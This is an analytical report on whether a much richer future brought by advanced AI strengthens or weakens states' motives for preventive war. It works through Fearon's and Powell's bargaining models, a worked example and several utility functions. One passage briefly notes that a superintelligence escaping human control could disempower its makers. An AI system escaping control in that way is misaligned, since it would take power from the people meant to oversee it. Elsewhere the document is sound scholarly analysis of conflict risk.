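# Does a Richer Future After Advanced AI Make Preventive War More or Less Attractive?

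## Preventive war and the two effects of a richer future

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker's leaders fear a future in which the rival can dictate terms, even if they don't think it is about to attack or ever will. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could create such a future because the first country to build it might pull far ahead of the others. AI could also make everyone much richer. States would then have more to lose in a war, but the shift in power would also give a state that falls behind more to lose by keeping the peace. A richer future may therefore make a preventive attack more or less attractive, depending on the case.

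German leaders faced a version of this choice in 1914. Russia's military power was growing, and they expected the growth to continue. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) counts this fear among the reasons Germany was willing to run a serious risk of general war. Even if a stronger Russia never invaded anyone, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders thought would endanger the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Fearon does not treat 1914 as a pure case of preventive war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, so the preventive motive probably raised the risk of war in combination with other causes.

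A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than have a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can believe a promise not to. The danger there comes from the advantage of shooting first, whereas in a preventive war it comes from one side losing ground over time. Fearon judges preventive motives the more common and important of the two, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Powell (2006), another political scientist, finds the same basic mechanism behind both kinds of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney 2025), a post by an AI policy researcher, uses "pre-emptive war" for an attack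 meant to keep a rival from ever reaching a dominant position, which this report calls preventive war.

### Why a settlement can fail

War is hard to explain if states act rationally. Fighting harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils a war would produce. Fearon argues that older explanations show why war might look worthwhile to one side, but not why the two sides could not find a bargain that both preferred to war.

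An invented example shows how a bargain can fail. Two states, Upland and Lowland, share a river whose tolls will bring in $1 million a year for the next ten years. If they fight, the winner collects all the tolls and each side spends $1 million on the war. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $5 million in tolls from fighting, or $4 million after the cost of the war. Both are therefore better off with any treaty that gives each more than $4 million, such as $5.5 million for Upland and $4.5 million for Lowland.

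Now suppose Upland is building a fleet, and everyone knows it will raise Upland's chance of winning to nine in ten by next year. Nine million dollars of tolls will then remain. Lowland's one chance in ten of winning them will be worth $0.9 million, which is less than the cost of fighting, so Upland will be able to take every toll without Lowland going to war. Lowland's leaders can foresee this. Upland can hand over at most this year's $1 million before its fleet is ready. It can promise Lowland more, but it will later have no reason to keep that promise. A war now is worth $4 million to Lowland, so Lowland attacks, and both states end up worse off than under the treaty.

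This is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. Neither state is mistaken about the odds or unusually greedy. Upland sincerely wants to avoid the war but cannot. Lowland does not expect an invasion. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown.

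Either of two changes would prevent the war. If fighting cost each side $4.5 million, Lowland could expect only $500,000 from a war, and this year's tolls would be enough to buy it off. More generally, in Fearon's model of two states that deal with each other indefinitely, a preventive attack becomes rational when the expected loss of power is large enough relative to the cost of war. Upland could also limit its own strength. If it scrapped enough ships to leave Lowland a 45 percent chance of winning next year, and also gave up this year's tolls, Lowland would get about $4.05 million from peace and have no reason to attack. Fearon points out that rising states sometimes have an incentive to limit their own power, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains, as a way of doing so.

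Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. AI makes this worse. Delaney notes that satellites can reveal tanks and the size of data centers, but not which algorithms the data centers run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count planes or missiles. Two governments could each believe they were likely to win. But bluffing and miscalculation can start a war at any level of wealth. The prospect of a much richer future affects the commitment problem most directly, because it changes how much the stronger side could later refuse to share.

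### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Rendall and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), as AI far more capable than that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems already do much of the work of building AI systems, and if each generation speeds up the making of the next, capabilities could climb very fast, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A rival would then have less time to catch up or negotiate.

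A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can secure the outcomes it wants and keep that position indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Hendrycks and colleagues divide military advantage from AI into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in most matters, but their nuclear weapons still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can overcome even nuclear deterrence and decide its rivals' fate. Only the strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

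A lead in software could become a lead of this kind in several ways. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the think tank IAPS, describes a leader that uses its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development while it builds an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. New weapons could speed this up. Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and missile defenses that would remove a rival's ability to strike back. Delaney's personal judgment is that a country that builds superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of going on to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But Rendall and colleagues cite a later essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, as well as other writers who expect espionage to make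 any lead short-lived.

### More to lose in a war, more to lose by being dominated

A war just before a period of great abundance can destroy more than the same war would in ordinary times, because it puts at risk both the people and cities of the present and everything that they and their descendants would have gone on to enjoy. Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, has made the best-known case that this favors peace. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists, Drexler (2018) argues that vastly greater resources would weaken the incentive to fight over shares, and that trying to grab everything has a negative expected value once the risk of conflict is included. Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues directly that the losses from a war, which might be global, could easily outweigh the extra gain from a grossly unequal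 share. The argument assumes that each side can expect a tolerable share without fighting. Drexler acknowledges this difficulty in the essay, granting that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also holds that unequal resources need not make anyone insecure, but does not defend that claim there.

The same wealth also makes it worse to end up under someone else's control. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may expect to receive only what the rival chooses to give it, and the richer the future, the more it could miss out on. Delaney stresses that no outside power could hold the winner to treaties signed before its victory, so other countries would depend on its goodwill for their sovereignty. In Delaney's account, most states would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it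 would share the proceeds and leave others alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence to the position of the Conquistadors against the Aztecs, and warn that merely pursuing it could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes", for example by sabotaging the leading AI project. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

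Drexler addresses a somewhat different question from Delaney and from Hendrycks and colleagues. Drexler considers how much a bigger share is worth to a state that will do well anyway. Delaney and Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that may not do well at all, and much of their argument would hold in a world no richer than today's, since conquest is frightening at any level of wealth. It is unclear what abundance adds to that fear. If the dominant state would leave its rivals a small slice of an enormous total, the rivals might be materially better off than ever, and the case for attacking would rest on whatever else they had lost.

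Rendall and colleagues write that growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but that uneven growth and sudden shifts of power have led to wars since the time of Thucydides. They conclude that the net effect is very hard to predict. Whichever effect is stronger, a superintelligence that escaped human control could disempower its makers along with everyone else. The IAPS review observes that this would be no better for China than American dominance. A government that takes this risk seriously has a reason to fear its rival's project even if it trusts the rival's intentions.

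### The question in late 2026

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give several reasons to doubt that any state would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a place where the rivalry could turn violent. They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which matters because a state has a motive for preventive war only if its rival's rise looks both likely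 and dangerous.

The leaders of the United States and China now discuss AI in person. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to a White House statement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The phrase can therefore mean AI in general in official statements, so the dialogue's name is weak evidence that the talks will focus on superintelligence.

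Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Xinhua account mentions no such agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that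 more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

An understanding of this sort could lower the risk that a machine starts a war by accident, but it does not address the commitment problem. Keeping a human in the chain of command determines who orders an attack, but it does not constrain what either country would do once it had a large lead.

### Five quantities to estimate

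To find out which effect is larger in a given case, a reader has to make at least rough numerical estimates of five things from the point of view of the state considering an attack.

- **V**, the expected future, is the total value that both sides expect the future to hold if they do not fight, counting today's total as 1. A V of 1,000 stands for a future worth a thousand times the present.
- **s**, the share if dominated, is the fraction of V that the state expects to receive if it holds back and its rival gains the upper hand.
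- **w**, the share after attacking, is the fraction of the surviving future that the attacker expects on average. It includes the chance that the attack fails, so it can be low even for a state that would take everything if it won.
- **d**, the fraction destroyed, is the part of the future's value that the war itself wipes out, whoever wins.
- **c**, the fixed cost, covers war losses that do not grow with V, such as today's lives and buildings, in the same units as V.

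Drexler's point about destruction concerns d, and the fear of domination concerns the gap between w and s. In the river story, with one year's tolls as the unit, V is 10. Lowland's w is one half. Its s is one tenth, because Upland can hand over only this year's tolls before its fleet is ready. The fighting leaves the tolls intact, so d is zero and the war's only loss is c, which is 1.

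## Writing down the calculation and scaling up the future's value

For the state considering an attack, waiting is worth sV. Attacking is worth w(1 − d)V − c, its share of what survives the war minus the fixed cost. Attacking therefore beats waiting when

(w(1 − d) − s)V > c

The expression in the outer brackets is the attacker's net gain in share, which is the fraction of the original future it can expect after fighting minus the fraction it could expect without fighting. For Lowland in the river story, this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, or four of the ten years' tolls. The fixed cost is only one year's tolls, so Lowland attacks.

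The test applies to a state that values resources linearly, meaning that it counts twice the wealth as twice as good, however rich it already is. It is also indifferent between a 50% chance of getting all of the future's resources and a guaranteed half.

### How the answer depends on V

If c is zero, V cancels, and attacking beats waiting when w(1 − d) > s, however much the future is worth. V also cancels if the cost grows in proportion to it. If the cost is kV, where k is a constant fraction, the test becomes w(1 − d) − s > k. Drexler is right that a war would destroy more in a richer world, and Delaney is right that domination would mean a larger loss, but here the two losses grow at the same rate, so abundance by itself favors neither peace nor war.

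With a fixed cost c, the decision depends on V, the value of the future. Suppose w is 0.5, s is 0.1 and the war would destroy 30 percent of the future's value (d = 0.3). The attacker can expect 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent of the original future, compared with 10 percent if it waits. It gains 25 percent of V by attacking, which exceeds the fixed cost once V is greater than 4c. If the fixed cost equals everything the present is worth (c = 1), attacking pays only when the future is worth more than four times the present. In general, whenever w(1 − d) exceeds s, attacking pays above V = c/(w(1 − d) − s), and each increase in V makes it more attractive.

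Now suppose the war would destroy 85 percent instead. The attacker can expect 7.5 percent of the original future, which is less than the 10 percent it would get by waiting. Attacking is therefore worse than waiting at any value of V, and the gap grows as V increases. With V at 1,000 and c at 1, attacking is worth 74 and waiting is worth 100. With V at 10,000, the figures are 749 and 1,000.

The effect of V therefore changes direction where w(1 − d) equals s, or d = 1 − s/w, which is 0.8 with these shares. When d is below that break-even, abundance strengthens the case for attacking if there is a fixed cost, and when d is above it, abundance strengthens the case for peace.

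At any particular V, the fixed cost lowers the amount of destruction that an attacker should accept. With w at 0.5, s at 0.1 and c at 1, the limits are:

| Value of the future (V) | Attacking pays only if d is below |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.798 |
| Without limit | 0.80 |

Nearly all of the change happens before V reaches 100. If a leader already expects a hundredfold gain from AI, learning that the gain will be a millionfold would barely affect the case for attacking, unless it also changes w, s or d. But the loss from a mistake keeps growing with V. If V is 1,000, a leader who expects a war to destroy 30 percent of the future calculates a net gain of 249 from attacking. If the war actually destroys 85 percent, attacking brings a net loss of 26. With V at a million, that loss is about 25,000.

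Only some of a war's losses are fixed. A bombed bridge costs about the same to replace whether or not AI later makes the country rich. But a person killed in the war also loses the rich future, and that part of the loss grows with V. Counting deaths only in c, at a value taken from today's world, therefore understates a war's losses when the world is about to become much richer.

### A one-time cost of war

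The basic test takes s as given, but in formal models of preventive war, s is calculated from what the stronger side could later demand. In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something worth 1 in each period, forever. Each period, A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in every later one, and the winner gets everything from then on. Both states discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff in the next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. Fighting lowers B's payoff by a one-time amount, cB.

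Once A has grown stronger, it demands p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every period, which leaves B just willing to accept. The most A can do for B beforehand is to demand nothing in the first period. B does better by attacking at once when

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how much A's chances improve, after discounting. The right side is surprisingly small when δ is close to 1, because peace does not save B the whole cost of war. A's later demands are larger precisely because B wants to avoid that cost, and over time they take δcB from B. Waiting therefore saves it only cB − δcB. (The formula holds as long as A's later demand falls short of everything. In the river story Upland can take every toll, so its demand has already reached that ceiling.)

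The scale of the stakes enters this condition through cB. Fearon points out that the cost terms measure the costs of war relative to its possible benefits. Two states with little to gain from beating each other have a large c even if neither expects much damage.

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.50 to 0.57, δ is 0.9 and cB is 2, meaning that a war would cost B twice the value of one period's stakes. War now is worth 3 to B and peace is worth 3.07, so B keeps the peace. If the stakes in every period double while the physical cost of the war stays the same, cB falls to 1. In the original units, war is now worth 8 and peace 7.94, so B attacks. If the cost of the war doubles along with the stakes, cB is still 2 and B still prefers peace. If A's chance will rise only to 0.55, δp2 is less than p1, and no increase in the stakes makes B attack. Fearon does not discuss a world that grows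 richer, but in the model, as in the basic test, the result depends on whether the cost of war grows with the stakes.

### Destruction as a fraction of the stakes

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell instead models the damage from war as a fraction d of everything the two sides could have divided. The argument covers coups and civil wars as well as preventive attacks. For two states, one rising and one declining, it goes as follows.

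The states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. The whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 10 if δ is 0.9. Either state can fight to lock in an expected share of what survives. The rising state would win with probability p, so by fighting now it can lock in p(1 − d)/(1 − δ), and the declining state can lock in (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Next period the rising state's chance of winning increases to p′, and it could then lock in p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

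To prevent an attack now, the rising state has to offer the declining state at least as much as the declining state can lock in by attacking. It can hand over all of the current period's benefit and promise part of the later benefits. But it will never settle for less than it could get by fighting next period, which is p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The most it can credibly promise is therefore the total value of the future benefits minus that amount, all discounted by δ. If this promise and the current benefit together are worth less than what the declining state can lock in, the declining state attacks.

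Powell rearranges this into a general condition. Peace breaks down when the per-period shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting the amount each side could secure by fighting. With a constant stream of benefits and a constant d, the condition simplifies to

δp′ − p > d/(1 − d)

If every period's benefit becomes a thousand times larger, the condition does not change. The two sides have a thousand times more to gain from a deal (the bargaining surplus), but the rising state will also be able to take a thousand times more later. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes Powell's limiting case, in which the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, has to exceed d.

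Powell assumes that war destroys a constant fraction of the future's value, and the invariance follows from that assumption, so the result is not evidence that wars in a richer world would actually do this. The assumption is reasonable for a war that wrecks the industries or institutions on which the future benefits depend. Fearon's one-time cost fits a war whose damage is much the same however rich the survivors later become. A real war would do both kinds of damage.

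The river story shows that the difference can decide whether Lowland attacks. With a fleet, Upland could expect $7.1 million from fighting over the remaining $9 million of tolls, so the most it could credibly leave Lowland is $1.9 million. Adding this year's tolls brings its best offer to $2.9 million. Upland offers more here than in the original story, where it takes everything it can, but Lowland still does better by fighting for an expected $4 million. If the tolls are half as large and the war is as expensive as before, fighting is worth $1.5 million to Lowland and Upland can credibly offer $1.95 million, so a peaceful deal is possible. If the cost of the war is halved as well, fighting is worth $2 million and the best offer is $1.45 million, so Lowland attacks, as it did with the larger tolls.

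### Where the share if dominated comes from

In Powell's model, war is possible only if δp′ − p exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that the war would destroy. If d is 30 percent, the threshold is about 0.43. If d is half or more, the threshold is at least 1, and no shift in power is large enough because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. By contrast, with s at 0.1 and w at 0.5, the basic test put the break-even level of destruction at 80 percent.

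The gap comes from s, the declining state's share. In the terms of the basic test, Powell's condition has c = 0, w = 1 − p and s = 1 − δp′(1 − d). The declining state's share is high when war is destructive, because the rising state would lose a great deal in a later war and will accept a smaller share to avoid one. If a war would destroy half the stakes, the rising state can credibly leave its rival at least half of them.

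An s of 0.1 therefore describes a rival that will be able to win a later war with little destruction, which a decisive strategic advantage could make possible. Suppose a war now would be an even contest, but the rival will later have a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroys nothing. With δ close to 1, the share the rival can credibly promise the weaker state falls to about 5 percent, and the weaker state does better by attacking now even if the war destroys almost 90 percent of the future's value. The danger of preventive war is greatest when war is about to become much less destructive for the stronger side.

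In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that even a state certain to lose a war can hold out for a concession, because fighting would still impose losses on the winner. Those losses limit the concession, so if they stay fixed as V grows, the concession becomes a smaller share of V. A rival that would lose 1 by conquering a future worth 10 might concede a tenth of it to avoid fighting, but if the future were worth 1,000, it might concede only a thousandth. Holding s constant while raising V can therefore understate how much abundance adds to the motive for attack.

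The speed of the shift in power also affects whether the declining state attacks. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes (d = 0.2) and δ is 0.9. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in one period, δp′ − p is 0.31. That exceeds d/(1 − d), which is 0.25, so the declining state attacks. If the same rise takes four periods, at 0.1 a period, the two sides can find a series of bargains that neither wants to break, because the rising state can make concessions at each stage while it still has reason to fear a war. An intelligence explosion would therefore be dangerous even if it made nobody richer, since a shift that would otherwise leave years for concessions could happen in a few weeks.

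### Rich countries, poor countries and bad harvests

Research on civil war has found a similar cancellation. In a richer country, people give up more by fighting, but there is also more to seize. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a project page on work by the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel, gives this as the reason an older family of models has trouble. Their related paper, *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (2009), formally modeled the long-standing explanation that civil wars happen in poor countries because the poor give up little when they leave their work to fight, and found that it fails.

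The same explanation does work for sudden falls in income, which often come just before civil wars. Suppose that each of two groups must give up this year's harvest to fight, and that the expected gain from victory, all of it in later years, is worth 0.8 of a normal harvest. Neither group fights in a normal year. If the country is ten times richer, both the harvest and the prize are ten times larger, and still neither fights. But if a drought cuts this year's harvest to 0.2 of normal and leaves later harvests unchanged, each group would give up only 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.8. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that mutual fear makes fighting more likely when neither side is sure about the state of the economy.

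Greater wealth cancels out of the calculation only if it raises the value of the present and the future alike. The drought lowers the value of the present but doesn't change that of the future. AI could make the future more valuable without changing the present much, so its gains may not cancel out if they arrive well after the costs of a war.

iiG contrasts the models in which wealth cancels with models of failed bargaining, naming Fearon and Powell, in which it says that a bigger prize means a bigger incentive to fight. That is true when the cost of fighting stays fixed. It is not true of the condition in Powell's 2006 paper when the cost is a constant fraction of the prize.

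Poor countries have more civil wars. If differences in wealth cancel out in the decision to fight, something else that goes with poverty must explain this pattern. AI might raise incomes without changing that other factor, so comparing rich and poor societies could mislead anyone trying to predict how wealth from AI will affect the risk of war.

### What the linear test leaves out

Even when attacking beats waiting, the rival may be able to prevent war by offering better terms. Powell shows that such terms always exist in principle as long as fighting is destructive, even if the prize cannot be divided. Two states that each want the whole of an indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds they would have in a war, and avoid the destruction. But it is hard to get the loser to accept the result. A state using the basic test should therefore set s at the best share its rival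 can credibly offer, which may be higher than the share it receives now.

The test also uses a single estimate of w, while each government makes its own. Fearon illustrates the problem with two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both know the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split will satisfy them both.

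Raising the stakes in this example makes smaller disagreements dangerous. With $100 at stake and fighting costs of $20 each, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 140 percent to rule out every deal. With $10,000 at stake and the same costs, anything above 100.4 percent is enough. Two governments could differ by that much after reading the same intelligence report. If the costs rise in proportion to the stakes, the threshold stays at 140 percent.

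But better information does not always prevent war. Powell notes that Britain became more confident about what sort of adversary it faced after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and that this made war more likely. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

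Peace can also be expensive. Powell and Slantchev both observe that a state may have to keep arming for as long as the threat lasts, and that it may prefer to fight if removing the threat would cost less. If attacking would save the state an amount a in future military spending, the right side of the basic test becomes c − a. In the example of a war that destroys 85 percent of the future, with V at 100 and c at 1, attacking is worth 6.5 and waiting is worth 10 minus whatever the state has to spend on arms. Attacking is therefore better only if that spending exceeds 3.5. Without arms spending, no V could make this attack worthwhile. If military spending grows with the economy, the motive to attack could persist however rich both sides became.

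The person who decides on war may not bear its costs. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets this problem aside, though he considers it very important in practice. Slantchev adds that a ruler in danger of losing power at home may prefer to gamble on war. A leader who can stay safe during the fighting may also face a personal fixed cost close to zero. An attack can then look attractive to that leader even when V is too small to justify it for the country as a whole.

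Finally, w is an average, so a w of 0.5 may describe an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Under a linear test, that chance is worth the same as a guaranteed half. Fearon assumes that leaders are neutral toward risk or averse to it, with Hitler as a possible exception, and compares a leader who enjoys risk to a compulsive gambler. Most leaders would presumably take the guaranteed half, especially if half of a very rich future already gives them nearly everything they want.

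## Choosing how much very large gains are worth to a state

A second million dollars usually changes a person's life less than the first, and the same may be true of countries. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites research finding that wealthy nations had often passed the point where using more resources adds much to well-being.

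Logarithmic utility is a common way to represent this. Each doubling of resources adds the same satisfaction, however rich the owner already is. With natural logarithms, a doubling is worth 0.69 units and a thousandfold increase, about ten doublings, is worth 6.91. Drexler uses this function to argue that abundance favors peace.

### The abundance argument

Drexler begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources. Suppose each holds 0.5 of a total of 1. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

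The total then grows by 50 percent, to 1.5. An equal split would give each side 0.75, so both can gain. But if one side takes 90 percent, it gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. Drexler accepts that the temptation to grab remains strong at this level of growth.

Finally, the total grows a thousandfold. A side that takes 90 percent now gets 900, but the other gets 100, which is 200 times what it has today. Drexler points out in his talk that this reverses which kind of greed hurts the other side more. After 50 percent growth, taking 90 percent of the total hurts it more than taking all of the growth, which would leave it with its original 0.5. After thousandfold growth, taking all of the growth is much worse, because the other side would still have only 0.5 instead of 100.

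Under logarithmic utility, moving from 50 percent to 90 percent of the future adds 0.59 units whatever V is, because it always multiplies the owner's resources by 1.8. The fair share, half of the future, becomes more valuable as V grows. It is worth 0.41 units more than today's holdings when V is 1.5, and 6.91 units more when V is 1,000. The extra gain from taking 90 percent therefore shrinks relative to the gain from cooperating, though not in absolute terms.

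Drexler doesn't quantify the risk of conflict that greed brings, but we can calculate how much risk makes grabbing more than a fair share not worthwhile. Suppose a state that tries and fails is left with the 0.5 it holds today, while a state that doesn't try is guaranteed its fair share, half of the future. With V at 1.5, success is worth 0.99 units, the fair share 0.41 and failure nothing, so grabbing stops being worthwhile when the risk of failure reaches 59 percent. With V at 1,000, success is worth 7.50 and the fair share 6.91, so the limit is about 8 percent. In general, the limit is 0.59/(ln V + 0.59), where ln is the natural logarithm.

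A linear leader in the same position would accept a risk of up to 71 percent when V is 1.5 and up to 44 percent when V is 1,000. The limit would never fall much below 44 percent, however rich the future became.

The 8 percent figure also depends on what happens after a failed grab. In the example, a state that fails gets none of the growth. If the loser instead still received 10 percent of the rich future, every outcome would grow in proportion to V, and the limit would be 27 percent whether V was 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance discourages a grab only if failure would put that abundance at risk, for example because a war would destroy it or the victor would share none of it.

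MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that decision-makers who knew what was coming might care much more about managing the transition well than about securing a slightly larger share of the gains. But they expect states such as the United States and China to compete by default, perhaps by sabotaging each other, and warn that only a few actors could end up with the gains.

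### Problems with a fixed logarithmic function

Drexler's essay includes a footnote on why the logarithmic function is an imperfect model. Imagine someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario the income either stays the same or doubles to $200,000. In the other it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. The function gives both doublings the same value, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it. (What leaders use as their reference point is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

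According to the footnote, the argument also depends on leaders facing effectively a single decision about a very large expansion. The world economy has grown around 3.5 percent a year, by the essay's estimate. At that rate, 50 percent growth takes about 12 years and thousandfold growth takes about 200, so a leader who looks a decade or two ahead is always in something like the second of Drexler's three situations. Even if AI brings the same thousandfold growth much sooner, leaders may see it as a series of smaller steps. If it comes in three tenfold steps, and a state whose grab fails loses only the growth from the current step, the highest acceptable risk at each step is 20 percent, compared with 8 percent for a leader who considers the whole expansion at once.

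One way to capture the intuition about the two incomes is bounded utility, in which satisfaction approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. A simple version is x/(x + 0.5), where x is the state's resources. Today's 0.5 is worth half the ceiling. When V is 1,000, half the future is worth 99.90 percent of the ceiling and nine tenths is worth 99.94 percent. A state with this function would not grab if the risk of failure were even one in a thousand.

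It is unclear which function suits a state. The evidence on well-being concerns how much people benefit from what their country consumes, but a government may have other uses for resources. If it wants to support as large a population as possible at a given standard of living, twice the resources support about twice as many people, and linear utility is reasonable. Bounded utility fits better if it wants every citizen to have good housing and medicine. Drexler says in the talk that he uses the logarithm for illustration, and the essay notes that people can satisfy some desires completely, which would make gains lose value faster than a logarithm implies.

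### From greed to fear

So far we have assumed that each side could have half of the future if neither grabbed more. But a state considering a preventive attack may expect much less if it waits, so the relevant comparison is between parity (half of V) and what it would receive if its rival dominated.

Suppose first that a state would receive 10 percent of V if dominated and half of V under parity. Under logarithmic utility, parity is then better than domination by 1.61 units at every V, because the parity share is always five times as large. A larger V makes the dominated state richer but doesn't change how much utility it loses by being dominated.

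If the dominated state would receive a fixed 0.5, the same as it has today, the gap between parity and domination is 0.41 units when V is 1.5, 6.91 when V is 1,000 and 13.82 when V is a million. The gap grows without limit as V rises, even though domination never makes the state poorer than it is now.

Whether domination leaves a state with a fixed amount or a share of V can determine whether abundance makes an attack more or less attractive. Suppose a successful attack would secure half of the future without destroying any of it, and a failed attack would leave the attacker with a tenth of what it has today. If domination leaves the state with a fixed amount, the chance of success needed to justify an attack falls from 85 percent when V is 1.5 to 25 percent when V is 1,000, so a richer future makes an attack more attractive. If domination leaves it with 10 percent of V, the required chance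 rises from 41 percent to 83 percent over the same range, and an attack becomes less attractive.

The destruction caused by war also matters more to a state that expects a share of the future under domination than to one that expects a fixed amount. If a successful war destroyed 90 percent of a future worth 1,000, the attacker's half would be worth 50. That is still a hundred times its holdings today, so a state that expects a fixed amount would attack if its chance of success were better than one in three. A state that expects 10 percent of the future would receive 100 by waiting, so it would not attack even if it were certain to win.

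The three utility functions give very different results when V is 1,000. The first row of the table uses the earlier example, in which a failed grab leaves a state with what it has today. The other two rows use this section's example, in which a failed attack leaves it with a tenth of that.

| With V at 1,000 | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of failure at which grabbing 90 percent pays | 44% | 8% | 0.09% |
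| Lowest chance of success at which attacking pays, if a dominated state gets 10 percent of V | 20% | 83% | 99.6% |
| Lowest chance of success at which attacking pays, if a dominated state gets only what it has today | 0.09% | 25% | 45% |

Drexler's conclusion about greed holds up well under both the logarithmic and the bounded function. It also extends to fear if a dominated state would receive a reasonable fraction of the future. With bounded utility, a state that would receive 10 percent of V if dominated would attack only if it were nearly certain of success.

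The last row is less reassuring, because even a state with bounded utility would attack if its chance of success were better than 45 percent. Such a state cares almost nothing about the difference between 500 and 900, but it cares a lot about the difference between 0.5 and 500. Much therefore depends on whether the dominant state could guarantee its rivals a share of the growth. A small share might be enough, since one percent of a future worth 1,000 is 10, or 20 times what each side has today.

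Another problem with logarithmic utility is that it falls without limit as resources approach zero, so any chance of ending up with nothing counts as infinitely bad. This rules out attacking if a failed attack could leave a state with nothing, and rules out waiting if domination could. Anyone using the function has to decide how little a state could plausibly be left with, and that guess may affect the answer more than the estimate of V does.

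### Resources, rank and survival

These calculations assume that states care about how much they have. They may care more about whether they have more than other states. In *Priority and Position*, Freiman (2014) recounts that the soprano Maria Callas demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its second highest-paid singer. A richer opera house could pay all its singers more, but it could not meet this demand from two singers at once.

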